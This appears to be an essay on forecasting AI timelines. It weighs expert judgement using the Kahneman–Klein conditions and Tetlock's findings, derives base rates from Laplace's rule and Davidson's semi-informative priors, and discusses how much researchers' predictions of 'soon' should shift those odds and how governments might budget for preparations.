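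The long wait for human-level AI is evidence about AI itself, but it would be equally strong evidence if nobody had ever forecast a date.

If we have no idea when something will happen, we can't rule out next year. Yet some people conclude from "nobody can predict this" that "it won't happen soon". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander says that people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years. He describes a similar mistake, where someone argues that the future of AI is completely uncertain and concludes that everything will be fine.

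A forecast that gives an event a modest probability may not be wrong just because the event hasn't happened. Someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in each of the next five years is also giving a 59 percent chance that it won't arrive by then, so five years without it would be consistent with the forecast. This defence doesn't apply to Marvin Minsky, who said in 1967 that he was convinced of his forecast.

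Williams offers a better sceptical argument, which doesn't depend on anybody's record. Crazy things rarely happen, and believers in imminent superintelligence expect the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. A claim like that should start with a low probability. Williams is broadly sympathetic to this reasoning but doesn't think any of the sceptics' arguments is decisive, so sceptics should accept that the believers may be right. The argument also needs a number, because "rarely" could mean one time in ten or one in ten thousand.

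### When expert judgement can be trusted

How far the ratio rises above one depends on whether researchers can tell when "soon" is true. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgements are often right. When they explored their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that we should trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

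Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found the cues they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

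Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together rather than how good it is. Evidence that is both weak and redundant therefore makes people too confident. The AI Futures Project's latest dates have at least the redundancy problem, since several of its methods agree partly because they use the same estimate from METR.

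Experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Neither the experts nor their audience can easily see where the skill ends. Similarly, someone may be excellent at training AI models and have no special skill at predicting when those models will surpass people.

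The best-known evidence against experts is the political scientist Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could know.

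That conclusion goes further than the data support. Muehlhauser points out that "long-term" in Tetlock's 2005 results usually meant three to five years. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by then, and none of the 25-year ones. Accuracy did decline towards chance over five years, but by less than Muehlhauser expected from the way people cite the result. In Tetlock's later project, which identified the superforecasters, most questions concerned events only one to six months ahead. Politics may also be harder to predict than technology, where the work of many engineers can average out into a steady trend. Tetlock's findings are a good reason to give credentials little weight, but a weaker reason to think nobody can forecast AI ten years ahead.

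Armstrong and Sotala compared the task of predicting when AI will arrive with a list of ten features of tasks that experts do well. The only feature that clearly applied was that people expect and tolerate some errors. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that experts' disagreement undermines their authority. If people with similar skills and experience reach opposite conclusions, the skills and experience don't explain the conclusions. This is a little too strong, since one side may have learned something the other missed, but outsiders usually can't tell which side.

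Their verdict dates from 2012, when forecasters had almost nothing to practise on. Some parts of a forecast now come much closer to meeting the conditions:

| Part of the forecast | Is there a regular pattern? | How soon do forecasters learn whether they were right? |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's score on an existing benchmark | Usually, with some sudden jumps | Within a year |
| The length of software tasks AI can do in two years | Yes, though the doubling time has shortened | Several partial checks a year |
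| How much AI speeds up AI research | Perhaps, but the record is short | Slowly, and companies hold most of the data |
| AI's effects on jobs and the economy | Only a weak one so far | After years, and the causes are hard to separate |
| The time from automated AI research to superintelligence | Nobody knows | Not until it happens |

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar ordering by a different method. They rate trends in computing power, the amount of investment and the general movement towards earlier dates as highly robust signals, and specific dates for AGI as low in robustness. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, so a high rating doesn't mean a signal can predict a year.

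Where the conditions fail, we should treat researchers roughly as Armstrong and Sotala recommend treating non-experts. They suggest asking whether a prediction would be more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If an argument for superintelligence in 2028 wouldn't persuade us coming from an archbishop, a famous researcher's name shouldn't add much. It should add something if the researcher works at a leading company, because people there see models before they are released.

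### A starting figure from 70 years without success

Bayes' rule needs odds to start from. One crude way to get them is Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It begins by treating every possible chance of success, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

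(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Count each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as one attempt to build human-level AI. After 70 attempts and no success, the chance for next year is 1 in 72. The chance of at least one success in the next ten years is

1 − (71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 71/81 = 10/81, or about 12 percent

This figure is only an illustration, since the rule uses no information about AI except that people have tried for 70 years. The figure for superintelligence can't be higher, because a superintelligent machine would be at least human-level.

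*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains a serious flaw in the rule. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, which is more optimistic than anything even Simon predicted. The early figures also depend on how long an attempt is assumed to last. These assume one year. If an attempt lasts two years, the chance for the first decade falls to 83 percent, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99 percent. After 70 years this second problem has nearly disappeared, because all three lengths now give about 12 percent for the next decade. But the rule is probably still too optimistic, since it was far too optimistic at the start.

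Davidson fixes this by choosing the first year's chance, 1/*N*, from what we know about comparable projects. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* years of failure is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule sets *N* to 2. Davidson preferred values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central choice. Choosing 300 means believing in 1956 that AGI would more likely than not take about three centuries.

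Those values come from several reference classes, which are groups of similar cases. Davidson lists eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers achieved in a median of 75 years. He adjusts for the fact that a list of successes makes such goals look easier than they are, and gets a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that the chance should be below about 1 in 130. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Davidson considers all of these arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

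The starting year matters too. Besides 1956, Davidson considers 2000, which is roughly when people could first afford computing power comparable to the brain's. He also considers 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI becomes tiny, so he gives the ancient years less weight according to how slowly technology was advancing.

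The table applies the formula to the ten years from the end of 2026. The last two columns show the probability after researchers say "soon", if they are three or ten times more likely to say it when it is true than when it is false.

| First-year chance | Starting year | Before researchers speak | "Soon" is 3 times likelier if true | "Soon" is 10 times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 12% | 30% | 58% |
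| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 2000 | 27% | 53% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 1956 | 6% | 15% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 2000 | 7% | 19% | 44% |
| 1 in 300 | 1956 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1956 | 1% | 3% | 9% |

If the chance of achieving AGI in the first year is set at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower the chance for the next year only to 1 in 370. Nearly all of the pessimism in that estimate comes from the starting assumption that such a project takes centuries, rather than from the failures. Someone who puts the chance of AGI in the next decade at 3 percent and cites the field's missed dates as the reason may therefore be relying mostly on that assumption.

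Researchers' work or computing power may also be a better measure of past effort than calendar years. Both have grown so quickly that the next decade's effort will be large compared with all the effort so far. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4 percent when counting years, 8 percent when counting researchers' work and 15 percent when counting computing power. His overall estimate was 8 percent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

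None of these figures account for how capable AI already is. In 2021, Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By now the omission probably makes them too low. Reference classes can also go out of date. The figure of 1 in 170 for conjectures is based on a time when only people solved them, but in 2026 AI solved hundreds of open problems.

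### What a researcher's word adds

The first row of the table shows how the update works. A 12 percent chance means odds of 10 to 71. If researchers are equally likely to say "soon" whether or not it is true, the odds stay at 10 to 71. If they are three times likelier to say it when it is true, the odds become 30 to 71, or about 30 percent. If they are ten times likelier, the odds become 100 to 71, or about 58 percent. The starting odds come from the outside view, and the multiplier reflects whatever researchers know about the details of current progress.

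The ratio can't exceed one divided by the false-alarm rate, because researchers can't say "soon" more than 100 percent of the time when it is true. Suppose, for illustration, that leading researchers were saying "within ten years" at the start of two of the six decades between 1956 and 2016. The false-alarm rate would be a third, and the ratio could be at most three. A ratio of ten would require a false alarm in no more than one decade out of ten.

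Some AI researcher is always saying "soon", so one of them saying it today is almost no evidence. It is much rarer for most of a fixed group to say it. Most of Michie's respondents in 1972 didn't, and neither did most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016. A large shift in the answers of such a group deserves more weight than the certainty of any one member, even a famous one.

Listeners can easily give too much weight to agreement among several researchers. If three researchers each deserved a ratio of three and had reached their views independently, the combined ratio would be 27, which would raise the 12 percent to 79 percent. If all three had formed their views by reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, the combined ratio would be closer to three. A listener who has already raised the odds after reading the assessment should hardly raise them again when the researchers repeat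 its conclusion.

A ratio of around three seems reasonable for a confident forecast of human-level AI within ten years. It should be lower for superintelligence, because nobody has practice predicting the step beyond human-level AI. A higher ratio would be easy to defend for forecasts of next year's progress on software tasks, because forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

### Rules for using forecasts

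Few people will do this arithmetic whenever a chief executive gives an interview. Multiplying every predicted wait by a fixed factor is simpler, but a factor that corrects one group on one subject can't be applied to everyone who talks about AI. Simon's ten-year chess prediction took forty years to come true, which suggests a factor of four, and Benjamin Todd's review of recent claims by company leaders suggests one to three. But lengthening the predicted waits would have made the worst survey forecasts much worse. In 2016, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest in 34 years, and it took nine. Tripling their wait would have moved the date from 2050 to 2118.

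Another rule is to ignore people's opinions and extend the trends, which worked well both in Mullins's study and in the 2022 tournament. But extending a trend forecasts only the quantity being measured. Hans Moravec's arithmetic had this limitation, and so does the trend in task time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon, if any, would amount to superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues' test at least helps in choosing which trends to trust. They could imagine many histories in which Hanson's revolutions came at other times, but few in which technological civilisation endured but computers stopped improving.

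Averaging many forecasts removes individual quirks, and the group median in that tournament was a good deal more accurate than most of its members. It doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of one half, averaging a thousand forecasts is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which makes correlated errors likely. Averaging dates can also produce a year that nobody has argued for. The midpoint between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and Ege Erdil's 2040 is around 2033, years after one side expects the decisive change and years before the other does. Averaging the probabilities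 that forecasters assign to each year avoids this problem but does not remove the shared errors.

People with good forecasting scores deserve more attention than people with none, at least on questions like the ones they answered well. But the superforecasters' success with political questions didn't carry over to AI in the 2022 tournament, and the scores in the 2025 survey didn't show whose HLMI dates to believe. Among hundreds of entrants, a few will do very well by chance, and Kahneman and Klein note that such people are prone to an illusion of skill. Forecasters' assessments of their own records can also be unreliable. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check Ray Kurzweil's predictions, the results were surprisingly good, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

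Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for a range of futures rather than relying on a date for advanced AI, as defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Some measures, such as training government staff to evaluate AI systems, are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives. Others should wait for a trigger. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells it, while help for workers can wait for measured job losses, provided that governments have already set up the systems to deliver it.

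The trouble with this advice is that anyone setting a budget still has to judge how likely each future is, because money spent on one isn't available for another. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that preparing too early has drawbacks, including rules that favour large companies and research that nobody pursues. They also accept that, taken to extremes, the danger of being unprepared could justify almost any amount of spending.

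Still, budget decisions often require only a rough probability. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $20 billion of harm if human-level AI arrives within ten years, but would be useless otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance is above 5 percent. Someone who believes 12 percent and someone who believes 58 percent should both approve it, and only someone whose estimate is near the bottom of the table should refuse. If the preparations cost $10 billion, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and the decision depends heavily on how much to trust the researchers.

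Waiting for a trigger is also risky, because it may leave little time to act. One trigger Sarma and colleagues propose is AI that can complete multi-week software projects without help. If METR's task time horizon keeps doubling at its recent rate, it will pass two working weeks around May 2027, before a government that reviews its plans once a year could review them twice.
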